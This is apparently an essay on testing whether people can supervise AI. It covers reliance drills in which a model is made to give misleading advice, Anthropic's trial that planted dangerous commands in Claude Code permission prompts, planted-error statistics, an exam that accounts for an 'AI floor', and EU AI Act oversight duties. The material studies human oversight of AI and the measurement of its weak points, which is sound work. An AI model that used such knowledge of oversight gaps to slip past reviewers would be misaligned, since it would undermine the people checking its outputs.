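Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a similar exercise for people who take advice from AI. A reliance drill deliberately makes an AI system's output worse, to see whether users still follow it on a problem that they would have solved better alone. Hunter and colleagues compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. A drill has five steps:

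1. **Decide how to impair the AI.** The mistake should matter but not be too obvious. Investigators can edit an output by hand or instruct the model to mislead. In one example, the model GPT-4o mini, under such an instruction, confidently attributed a particular heart sound to the wrong heart defect.
2. **Assess the risk.** An unannounced drill during real work is more realistic, while one in a training environment is safer. For nuclear command and control, Hunter and colleagues would allow only the training environment.
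3. **Run the drill.** Users who reject the bad advice pass. The investigators stop those who try to follow it and flag them as possibly over-reliant.
4. **Look for side effects.** These include real harm, anxiety, and users who come to distrust good advice.
5. **Correct over-reliance.** Hunter and colleagues would start with a warning and move on to a course if the person keeps failing. If many people fail, the organisation may have to redesign the work or stop using the AI.

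The main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft replies to patients' emails. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small but medically important mistake, and the system would prevent the doctor from sending it.

A doctor who tries to send that email may have trusted the AI too much, or may not have known the right answer. Hunter and colleagues define only the first case as over-reliance, and the hospital cannot tell from the drill alone which occurred. It could find out by putting the same question to similar doctors without the AI's draft. If most of them answer correctly, over-reliance is the likelier explanation. If most do not, the doctors need medical training rather than a warning about AI. Hunter and colleagues also outline a randomised trial with about 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance, but they have no results from one.

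### Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a test much like a reliance drill on Claude Code's permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

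Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had rejected.

With so many testers, chance cannot explain the low figure; the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 16%. It is less clear how well the result applies to ordinary programmers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command deleted something. A programmer connected to her company's customer database might read more carefully. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful than usual.

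The 17% and 5% figures come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show it. If the timing was random, the fall from 17% to 5% shows that people checked less as the prompts piled up. If it was not, the people who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the beginning. The first explanation seems more likely, given the older research on complacency, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

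Anthropic was also promoting its automated check as a replacement for human approval, and it did not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. The trial is still strong evidence that many people will approve an obviously dangerous command in the middle of a long series of prompts, but weaker evidence of how often experienced programmers would do so on systems they care about.

### How many planted errors each person needs

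The 13.6% is a rate for the whole group and a poor guide to any one tester. With one planted command per person, the total would be the same whether 13.6% of testers read every prompt and the rest read none, or everyone had the same 13.6% chance of noticing. A second planted command per person would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, because about 143 people would have caught both in the first case and only about 19 in the second.

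Even 20 planted errors give only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, her observed rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from roughly 56% to 94%.

Chance variation in scores matters if a low score has consequences. Suppose a manager sends anyone who catches fewer than 14 of 20 planted errors on a training course. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% will score that low about 9% of the time by chance. In a team of ten such reviewers, there is about a 60% chance that at least one has to take the course.

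Showing that someone rarely misses errors takes longer. If a reviewer's true miss rate were 10%, her chance of catching *n* planted errors in a row would be 0.9ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 29, so 29 straight catches are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that her miss rate is below 10%. Lijo uses the same calculation to find how many clean drafts are needed to show that an AI rarely makes mistakes.

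| Miss rate to rule out | Planted errors needed, with none missed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A reviewer who misses one planted error has to catch 45 of 46 to support the same claim about a 10% miss rate. Even a reviewer who catches 95% of errors on average has only about a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row.

At one planted error per thousand emails, as in Hunter and colleagues' example, a doctor would have to handle 29,000 emails to see 29 planted errors. That rate is enough to measure how a large hospital's doctors perform as a group, but not to certify any one of them. If 2% of letters contained planted errors, a reviewer who handles 1,000 letters a quarter would see 29 in a little over four months.

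### Errors that look planted, or are the wrong kind

Staff may learn to recognise planted errors. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images from their own airport into which fictional weapons had been projected. After a correction for how the researchers chose the images, 34% had a visible fault or showed an improbable scene. Some weapons appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it in a bag. A screener who looks for such faults can score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

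Reviewers could spot a planted error in a letter from a change in writing style, an unusual edit time in the file, or a customer name nobody recognises. The insurer can avoid most of this by collecting mistakes its AI has really made, from complaints and random re-reviews, and inserting them into current drafts. It can also ask reviewers after each planted error whether they guessed it was a test.

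People inventing errors tend to add something, such as a wrong figure, but AI systems also leave things out. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewers, found that creating good errors often required deleting text. One deletion removed a sentence explaining how the study had calculated its main measure. The insurer could similarly delete the deadline for appealing against a rejected claim.

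Omissions may be harder to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 51% of planted false positives, where the AI reports something that is not there, but only 40% of planted false negatives, where it misses something that is. A test that plants only wrong figures could therefore overstate how well staff catch errors.

The choice of planted errors also affects what people look for. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which students searched for a rare T or O among other letters. The researchers then mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. When all the extra targets were Ts, students became better at finding Ts in the ordinary trials but no better at finding Os. Eye-tracking in a related experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling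 the more frequent target.

The insurer should expect something similar, although reviewing a letter is different from searching for a shape. If it plants only wrong payout amounts, staff may learn to check the amount and overlook the policy dates. It would do better to plant several kinds of error, roughly in line with how often they occur and how much harm they do, and to add new kinds regularly.

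### How error frequency changes detection

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to mind wandering.

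Planting errors makes errors more frequent, which may improve the performance it is supposed to measure. In Lijo's example, a sensible worker catches about 15% of errors when 1% of drafts are wrong. If planted errors led her to behave as though 3% were wrong, she would check for about six minutes and catch about 72%. The insurer would then record a catch rate of about 72%, although the rate was about 15% before testing began.

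An experiment on a real image-labelling platform supports part of this. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, had 290 users decide whether white blood cells were cancerous. For a third of the images, the platform told users the right answer after they responded. It gave no feedback on the rest, and 20% of those cells were cancerous throughout. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in the feedback images from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. At least part of the improvement therefore came from users being more willing to say "cancerous", rather than better at telling the cells apart.

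The evidence on false alarms is mixed. They stayed very low in Becker and colleagues' experiments even as people found more targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of several remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cases improved sensitivity no more than having two people screen each image. Planted errors may well improve checking, but a company should not assume they will.

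The practical approach is to plant errors at a low, steady rate indefinitely, so that the catch rate is measured under staff's normal working conditions, which include planted errors. If the insurer plants errors for only one month, the measured catch rate will probably be higher than the true rate the following month. The insurer could also compare a team that receives 1% planted errors with a similar team that receives 3%, to see how much the rate of planting affects checking.

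A second approver may not solve the problem of rare errors. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which students knew that 10% of the cells were cancerous but missed 51% of the cancerous ones on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because most students tended to make the same mistake.

### Planted errors that reach customers

Letting a planted error reach a customer would cause the harm that supervision is supposed to prevent. Anthropic avoided this by changing only the text of the prompt, and Hunter and colleagues' email system would block the message. The insurer can avoid it too if its software blocks the letter, instead of relying on a colleague to remember to stop it. A real customer is still waiting, however. At airports, the screener examines the bag again without the fictional weapon, and the insurer can likewise return the original draft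 to the queue for an ordinary review.

Some work is unsuitable for planted errors even with a block. A planted error might delay an urgent payment, or a worried reviewer might phone a customer about a problem that does not exist. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend drills in an emergency, and claims staff could have the same right.

### Staff trust and consent

Hunter and colleagues worry that staff who could be tricked at any moment may become anxious or switch to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. Employers can reduce this risk by telling people about the programme beforehand and keeping only the timing secret. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study does this, and its screeners know that the system measures their performance. Announcing the programme may make people more careful, but this is a benefit if the programme is permanent.

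Staff also need to know how their results will be used. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but the reliability figures support this only after a few hundred images. An office with 20 planted errors per person has a much weaker case for doing so. It could reasonably use early results for the team as a whole and show each person only their own.

Sending staff on a course each time they miss a planted error may achieve little. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company and found anti-phishing training ineffective against simulated scam emails. The training was about scams, not AI, but an insurer should test staff again after a course before assuming it worked.

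### Counting false alarms as well

Reviewers can raise their catch rate by objecting more often, and Buser (2023) makes the same point about baggage screeners in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. The airport study could not correct for this because the system recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners had rejected, and many of those were rightly rejected for containing too much liquid or breaking some other rule.

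The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Their sensitivity (d'), calculated from both rates, is about 1.1, compared with 2.9 for reviewer A.

The study also shows why the tester has to define a catch carefully. Experts agreed less with the planted errors than with correct ratings, but they changed their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21%) than after seeing a correct rating (17%). In an office, a reviewer checking a letter should be credited with a catch only if she corrects the error or stops the letter, not if she has doubts but approves it anyway.

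### A protocol for a small claims team

Suppose six people at the insurer each review 1,000 AI-drafted claims letters a quarter. They could run a programme like this:

1. **Agree on the rules.** The manager explains the programme, what share of letters it will affect, and who will see the results. Individual results stay private for the first two quarters and never affect pay. Someone outside the team's line management runs the tests.
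2. **Collect 20 errors.** Most should be mistakes that the AI has really made, and at least five should be omissions. Two experienced people confirm that each one is wrong and that a reviewer could find it in the customer's file in the normal time.
3. **Insert them at random.** Each person receives all 20 over the quarter, in a different order and in different customers' letters. This makes up about 2% of their work. Urgent payments are exempt.
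4. **Include 20 letters that are correct but surprising.** An unusually large payout that the policy does allow is a good example. These are real letters, so they need no block.
5. **Block and replace.** The software stops every planted error from leaving, whatever the reviewer decides, and sends the original draft to a colleague for review. The tester tries this out on dummy letters before the programme starts.
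6. **Give feedback on planted errors only.** The reviewer sees at once whether she caught the error and where the evidence was. When she rejects an ordinary letter, the software should not announce that it was "not a test". Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners may take such a message to mean that the bag is safe.
7. **Score both kinds of mistake.** The tester records catches, and has a second person check a sample of the ordinary letters that each reviewer changed. The 20 surprising letters can reveal someone who objects to anything unusual, but they are too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 2%.

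If each error takes ten minutes to insert and three to review, the 120 planted errors require about 26 hours a quarter, compared with 300 hours of ordinary review. Collecting the errors and checking the changed letters would take extra time.

After one quarter, the insurer can estimate the team's catch rate reasonably well. If the six people catch 96 of 120 planted errors, the 95% interval is roughly 72% to 87%. For one person who catches 32 of 40 over two quarters, the interval is still about 64% to 91%, which is narrow enough to identify someone like reviewer B but not to rank the other five.

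Knowing which errors are missed, and by whom, may be more useful than knowing the total. If nearly everyone misses a deleted appeal deadline, the insurer should change the form so that the deadline has its own box. If one person misses errors that the others catch, a colleague can go through those letters with her, and the next quarter's planted errors will show whether it helped. Twice a year, the insurer should also compare the team's catch rate for planted errors with its catch rate for real ones, as measured by a random re-review. If the team catches 85% of planted errors but only 61% of real ones, the planted errors are probably too easy.

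The protocol works less well for a document-review team whose members each handle perhaps 100 long contracts a quarter. At 2%, each person would see two planted errors a quarter and take almost four years to reach 29. Planting errors in a fifth of the contracts would be faster, but it would make errors far more common than usual and waste a lot of skilled time. The team could pool its results over a year to measure its performance as a group. To judge individuals, it would have to test them on closed files in a separate session, which is close to an exam.

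## Examining people before they are trusted to supervise

Planted errors and activity logs measure people who are already supervising. If a new reviewer at the insurer can't recognise a wrong payout, the company finds out only after she has spent weeks approving real payouts. Supporters of exams want people to show that they can supervise an AI system before anyone relies on them to do it, just as airlines test whether pilots can handle an engine failure before one happens.

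An exam also makes people easier to compare, since everyone can do the same tasks and the examiner knows the right answers. The examiner can include a mistake that would be disastrous in a real letter, because no customer will receive it. If a candidate misses the mistake, the examiner can ask her about it and learn whether she lacked the knowledge or did not check.

Deciding what the candidate has to do to pass is harder. The options range from finishing a course to doing a realistic task with a live AI assistant.

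### Courses, self-ratings and knowledge tests

A course certificate is weak evidence that someone can supervise AI, whatever its value under the EU's duty on AI literacy. If everyone who attends gets one, it cannot show who will check AI outputs. Everyone on Deloitte's team had taken training that covered checking those outputs against their sources.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic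 reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. There was no untrained group, so the course may still have helped, but completing it did not prove that a doctor could supervise AI reliably.

Self-ratings are easy to collect, and 13 of the 16 scales covered in *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) rely on them. A typical statement, from a survey of teachers in *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), is "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks".

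People's answers to such statements are a poor guide to their test scores. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three studies that had measured both and found an average correlation of 0.055. If that figure is right, an employer who picked someone from the top half by self-rating would have about a 52% chance of getting someone from the top half by test score, compared with 50% if they picked at random. The estimate is uncertain because all three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support. Among 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan, they found correlations of 0.07 to 0.24 between different parts of the self-rating and the test. Some groups of teachers overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so an employer could not correct the ratings by marking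 everyone down.

Questions about specific habits may work better than questions about general skill. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire by Lau and colleagues on whether people verify and reflect on what an AI tells them. People who scored higher judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool. However, an applicant who wants the job can easily claim to verify everything.

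The other three scales in Lintner's review count as "performance-based", but they are mainly knowledge tests, and candidates do no work with an AI. One has 30 multiple-choice questions and a sorting exercise, another has 20 multiple-choice questions for middle-school pupils, and the third has 56 statements that people mark true or false or rate on a scale. Lintner also found that nobody had examined the measurement error of any of the 16 scales. An employer setting a pass mark needs to know the size of that error, because a candidate who scores just below the mark might have passed on another day.

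Researchers have since produced more knowledge tests, and one of them has some evidence from actual work with an AI. *GLAT* (2024) presents a test of 20 multiple-choice questions. In one, an AI tool has summarised a research paper and the candidate chooses what to do next. The right answer is to check the summary against the paper, and 72% of 200 students in a pilot chose it. Picking that option from a printed list is much easier than checking a summary at work, which means finding and reading the paper.

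The researchers checked whether the test predicted performance by having 83 students with medical, healthcare or nursing backgrounds interpret charts with help from a chatbot. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the test did 0.22 standard deviations better on the task, after allowing for their skill with charts and their performance without the chatbot. Their self-rated skill with ChatGPT did not predict better performance. Skill with charts had a somewhat larger effect (0.32) than knowledge of AI, which fits Bainbridge's view that people need to know the work itself. The result shows that knowledge helps people use a chatbot, but the researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's answers, so the study does not show that knowledge also helps people catch its mistakes.

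The most direct evidence comes from watching someone do a realistic task with an AI that can go wrong. Verí cites a study of robotics training in the US Navy in which a task simulating the job revealed more about people's applied skill than general tests did. But he found no validated test of one person's ability to do everything that supervising an AI agent requires, such as giving it only the permissions it needs, noticing that its plan is out of date and checking its claim to have finished. (His search was targeted rather than exhaustive, so he may have missed one.)

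### How airlines examine pilots

Aviation has examined people who supervise automation for much longer. In Britain, an airline pilot's proficiency check is normally valid for six months under the Civil Aviation Authority's rule *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*. A separate "line check", on an ordinary flight, is valid for 12 months. Pilots need these checks for every type of aircraft they fly.

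The CAA's accompanying guidance, *AMC1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, lists what the proficiency check should include. The pilot abandons one take-off and continues another after an engine fails when the aircraft is already too fast to stop safely. On an aircraft with more than one engine, she then flies an instrument approach, breaks off a landing at the lowest permitted height and finally lands, all with one engine out. A qualified examiner conducts the check, preferably in a simulator because some of these failures would be too dangerous in the air. Over three years, the wider training programme should cover all major failures of the aircraft's systems.

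On the line check, the examiner assesses whether the pilot can carry out a complete flight, including the procedures before and after it, and how well she works with the crew. A captain must also show that she can manage the flight and make command decisions. Pilots who take turns flying the aircraft and monitoring it should pass in both roles. Poor teamwork alone is a reason to fail a pilot only if it could reduce the safety margin unacceptably.

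American aviation rules are similar. According to LegalFix's *§ 121.441*, captains must have had a proficiency check in the previous 12 months, and either another check or an approved simulator course in the previous six. A rule reprinted by CustomsMobile describes a simulator programme with one entirely normal flight and one that includes emergencies. The programme must give pilots a chance to show their monitoring skills.

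Much of this would suit an office. The insurer could test reviewers on errors they rarely meet, repeat the exam because unused skills fade, and use an examiner from outside the team. It could also re-examine reviewers when the AI model changes, as pilots are examined on a new type of aircraft. A reviewer who knows that the old model invented policy numbers may not know that its replacement gets the numbers right but leaves out exclusions. The insurer should choose the test errors from records of what has gone wrong, much as EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, bases the topics of one kind of pilot training on a large study of operational data.

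The comparison with pilots is weaker for noticing problems. A failed engine sets off warnings in the cockpit, and the pilot then follows a procedure she has practised. Much of her check concerns that response. But a letter with the wrong payout looks like any other letter, so an exam for office staff has to test whether they find the error at all.

### When the AI passes the exam

An exam in supervising AI should let candidates use an AI, since they will have one at work. Examiners have dealt with helpful tools before. The SAT, an American university entrance test, began allowing calculators in 1994, and the US national school assessment classifies its mathematics questions by whether a calculator helps. A calculator user still has to decide what to calculate, but Peh and colleagues point out that an AI assistant can often do the whole task, so a candidate who pastes in the question and submits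 the reply may score as well as an expert.

They call the AI's contribution to this problem the "AI floor". In its simplest form, the floor *c* is the chance that someone who only copies the AI's answer will pass an item, meaning one task in the exam. Let *F* be the chance that a candidate can do the human part of the item, such as noticing that the AI has used an old address. A candidate who can do it passes. One who cannot do it copies the AI's answer and passes with probability *c*. The overall chance of passing is:

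P = F + (1 − F)c = c + (1 − c)F

Multiple-choice tests have the same structure, because a candidate who doesn't know the answer can guess. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. The AI floor can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on what the AI can do.

The table compares a strong candidate, who can do the human part of nine out of ten items, with a weak candidate, who can do it for one out of ten.

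| AI floor (c) | Strong candidate passes (F = 0.9) | Weak candidate passes (F = 0.1) | Items needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 19% | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 92.5% | 32.5% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 55% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 91% | 19 |

The last column applies to a candidate with an even chance of being able to do the human part. How much an item reveals about such a person depends on how steeply the pass rate rises with ability and on how much luck affects a single result:

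information = slope² / [P × (1 − P)]

With no floor, P is 0.5 and the denominator is 0.25. With a floor of 0.5, P is 0.75 and the denominator is 0.1875, or three-quarters as large. The slope is half as steep, so its square is a quarter as large. A quarter divided by three-quarters is one-third, so the examiner needs three such items to learn as much as from one item without a floor. An exam of ten 20-minute tasks would grow from 3 hours 20 minutes to 10 hours. For a floor of c, the number of items is multiplied by (1 + c)/(1 − c).

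A short exam would let weak candidates through. Suppose the pass mark is seven items out of ten. Someone who can do the human part of only one item in five has less than a 0.1% chance of passing with no floor, but a 38% chance with a floor of 0.5.

The formula simplifies how real candidates behave. Some will edit part of the AI's answer, and others will fail a task they could have done. The formula is still a useful warning that a high average score may mostly reflect a good AI.

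### Making the person's part count

An examiner can measure the floor before testing any candidate by giving the task to the AI alone and marking the result. If the AI fails all five runs, the examiner can be 95% confident only that the floor is below 0.45. Showing that it is below 0.1 takes 29 failures in a row, by the same arithmetic as for 29 planted errors. The institute where Peh and colleagues work currently screens each item of its exam, the SIAA Standard, with five runs. This removes tasks the AI can easily do alone, but with a floor just under 0.45 the exam would still need 2.6 times as many items.

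The examiner also has to test more shortcuts than plain copying, because a lazy candidate might paste the task in pieces or pass each new message on to the AI. Peh and colleagues define the floor strictly, as the success rate of the best such shortcut. Small edits to the task can change the floor. One of their items relied on a mistake that the AI made in nine runs out of ten, and adding six facts that made no difference to the human task cut the mistake rate to four in ten. A new model could also change the floor, so the examiner has to repeat the screening after every upgrade.

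Another remedy is to switch the AI off once the candidate has submitted her work, then ask her about it. After writing a claims letter, for example, she might have to say what deadline it gives for an appeal. Peh and colleagues mark her answer right if it matches her letter, even if the deadline in the letter is wrong, because they mark that mistake separately. They cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code had passed every test. These questions catch someone who submitted the AI's answer without reading it, but not a reviewer who read the letter closely and never opened the customer's file. They may also favour people who read and write fluently.

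The examiner can also hold back information until the task has started. Halfway through the claims letter, for example, the candidate might receive a message saying the customer has cancelled the policy. A candidate who pasted everything into the AI at the start and ignores the message will submit an outdated answer, however good the model is. Someone who also pastes in the message may still pass, unless the AI mishandles it.

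Finally, the examiner can add errors to a draft, along with correct but surprising statements, as employers can in live work. The SIAA Standard uses ordinary code to insert the errors after the AI has written its draft. The designers first tried telling the AI to state a falsehood, but it refused in all five runs and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the error.

Some mistakes are too serious for good work elsewhere to make up for them. If a candidate puts private customer data into an unapproved tool, Peh and colleagues cap the mark for that item below the basic standard. If an examiner simply averaged the marks, a candidate who leaked a customer's medical history could still pass by writing excellent letters.

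### What the simulated candidates showed

In late October 2026, Peh and colleagues ran about 700 simulations of candidates taking shortcuts, all with one current commercial model. Many familiar ways of making a task harder did not stop the AI from doing it alone:

| What the designers tried | What the AI did without human help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put facts in a side panel | Used them once the candidate had pasted them in | Full marks in 5 of 5 runs, on three tasks |
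| Required a calculation with several steps | Got it right | 5 of 5 runs |
| Included two figures that conflict | Noticed the conflict | 10 of 10 runs |
| Wrote a rule into the materials | Followed it | 10 of 10 runs |
| Put errors in a draft and supplied the source | Corrected all of them | 10 of 10 and 5 of 5 runs |
| Gave an AI agent weak instructions | Acted safely anyway | Every run, with three sets of instructions |

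The errors in the draft matter most for supervision. If a candidate can paste the draft and its source back into the AI and get every error corrected, she has not shown that she can find errors herself. At work, though, asking the AI for a second check would be sensible, and the insurer's software could do this automatically. Human reviewers would then be useful mainly for errors the second check misses, so the exam should concentrate on those.

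A candidate who simply copied the AI's answers would fail ten of the 16 items in the main question bank on the work itself. Only three of those ten also held up against every stronger shortcut the designers tried. Three more did so only if the candidate pasted the task into the AI once and did not pass on later messages. The other four relied on questions that candidates answer with the AI switched off, as did five items that had used them from the start. The designers found no version of the remaining item that a copier would fail, so candidates have to do it without the AI.

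In November the designers graded 155 answers from plain copiers on 12 items. One answer (0.6%) reached the passing standard, on a version of the item that they have since revised. Allowing for chance, the true rate for such runs is probably below 4%. But an average can hide an item that is easy to pass by copying. The designers had already revised their items against the same model until copying stopped working, so a newer model or a cleverer shortcut could do better.

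The result also depends heavily on the passing standard. Another 85 of the 155 copied answers reached the basic standard of being correct and safe. If that had been enough to pass, about 55% of copiers would have passed, and more than three times as many items would have been needed. Correct work should fail if it only meets the basic standard, because a copier's work is only as good as the AI's and the employer is hiring someone for the occasions when the AI is wrong.

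Peh and colleagues report no data from real candidates. An AI assistant marked the 700 or so runs, and simulated people took the later trial exams. Those playing careful workers passed five items out of six. The simulations of bad workers were less useful because the AI still mostly behaved carefully when told to overshare data or object too often, so it is unclear how reliably the exam would fail a person who supervises badly. The institute is developing the SIAA Standard as a commercial product, so independent researchers should test it before employers use it to decide who supervises.

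### From the exam to an ordinary working day

Research on hiring gives some reason to expect a good exam to predict performance at work. It has found that work-sample tests, in which a candidate does a realistic piece of the job, are among the better predictors of job performance, although estimates vary. Peh and colleagues also cite research showing that performance on one such task only weakly predicts performance on another. An exam therefore needs many tasks, and the AI floor increases the number further.

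However, an exam score is probably closer to the best a reviewer can do than to how well she usually catches errors over a whole day. In an exam, she knows that someone has probably planted a mistake, so she has good reason to look for it. At work, she may have approved 60 sound letters in a row and have 40 left to check. Airport screeners did worse in covert tests than on projected images, and Anthropic's testers were less likely to reject the dangerous command after many prompts.

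This makes a clear fail more informative than a pass. Someone who cannot find a wrong payout with the file open, plenty of time and a warning that there may be errors is unlikely to find it in a busy week, but a person who passes may still not look for errors at work. Aviation makes a similar distinction between two kinds of check. The CAA's *GM1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking* explains that line checks are for normal conditions, while the other checks mainly prepare crews for emergencies. Even on a line check, the pilot knows that an examiner is watching. An office can measure routine behaviour less obtrusively by planting errors without telling staff when.

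To find out whether an exam predicts how well people supervise AI in routine work, researchers could recruit about 120 new reviewers from several insurers. Before starting work, everyone would take the exam and a knowledge test, and rate themselves. The researchers would keep the results secret. Everyone would start the job whatever their score, because otherwise nobody would learn how those who failed would have done. To protect customers, companies could have a second person check every letter with serious consequences.

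Over the next six months, each reviewer would receive 40 planted errors among her ordinary letters, along with some letters that were surprising but correct. Someone who had not seen the exam results would calculate her catch rate, false-alarm rate and sensitivity. This would test the exam better than asking managers who supervises well, because a manager may never hear about the errors a reviewer missed.

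Both measurements would contain some luck, which makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of exam × reliability of work measure)

If the true correlation were 0.5 and both reliabilities were 0.7, the researchers should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.35. With 120 people, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.18 to 0.50, which would show that the exam predicts something but not precisely how much. They should also check whether the exam predicts better than the knowledge test, the self-rating and previous experience in insurance, which are all cheaper.

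To test whether requiring the exam reduces errors, the insurers could choose half of their offices at random, require staff there to pass before reviewing letters alone, and compare how many wrong letters reach customers from each half. A correlation would not show that the requirement reduces errors. Requiring the exam might help even if its scores predict little, because people would study for it. It might also increase errors if managers assumed that certified staff needed no further checks.

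The researchers could plant another 40 errors per person during the second year to see how long an exam result stays useful. If the scores no longer predicted who caught the errors, an exam every two years would be too infrequent. They should separately analyse reviewers whose company had changed its AI model, because their exam would have tested them on a system they no longer supervise.

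## What regulators and courts accept as evidence of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act does not require the insurer to examine its reviewers or plant errors in their work. Even for high-risk systems, where human oversight is compulsory, the Act largely leaves organisations to work out how to prove they have it. Under data-protection law, a company that says a person, not a computer, made a decision may likewise have to show what that person did.

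The Act's high-risk category covers many systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine, including software that ranks job applicants. The insurer's letter-drafting tool probably falls outside it, because the only insurance systems the Act lists are those that assess risk and set prices for life and health cover.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 is mainly a rule for providers, the companies that develop AI systems. A guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), reproduces the article in full. The provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

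- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias);
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a recruiter using applicant-ranking software must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The overseers can be the employees who use the software or people from outside.

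The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Even this rule does not set a standard of accuracy.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety rules already cover.

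Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers all providers and deployers, including the insurer. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires them only to take measures to support the development of that literacy. According to its preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden on smaller ones. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) says that employers do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level of competence. A record of suitable training is therefore probably good evidence of compliance with Article 4, even though a training certificate is weak evidence that anyone can catch an AI's mistakes.

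### What documents can and cannot prove

For the other duties, it matters more whether an organisation produces documents or demonstrates what its people can do. The recruiter might offer either kind of evidence:

| Duty | Evidence on paper | Evidence of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits (Article 14) | Instructions and a course record | The overseer recognises an unusual career that the software ranks badly |
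| Remain aware of automation bias (Article 14) | A signed warning about over-reliance | She notices a wrong ranking among many sound ones |
| Override the output (Article 14) | A button and written permission | She overrides wrong rankings and leaves sound ones alone |
| Stop the system (Article 14) | A description of the stop procedure | She stops it in time during a drill |
| Have competence, training and authority (Article 26) | Qualifications and a job description | She performs well on realistic cases, and managers accept her corrections |

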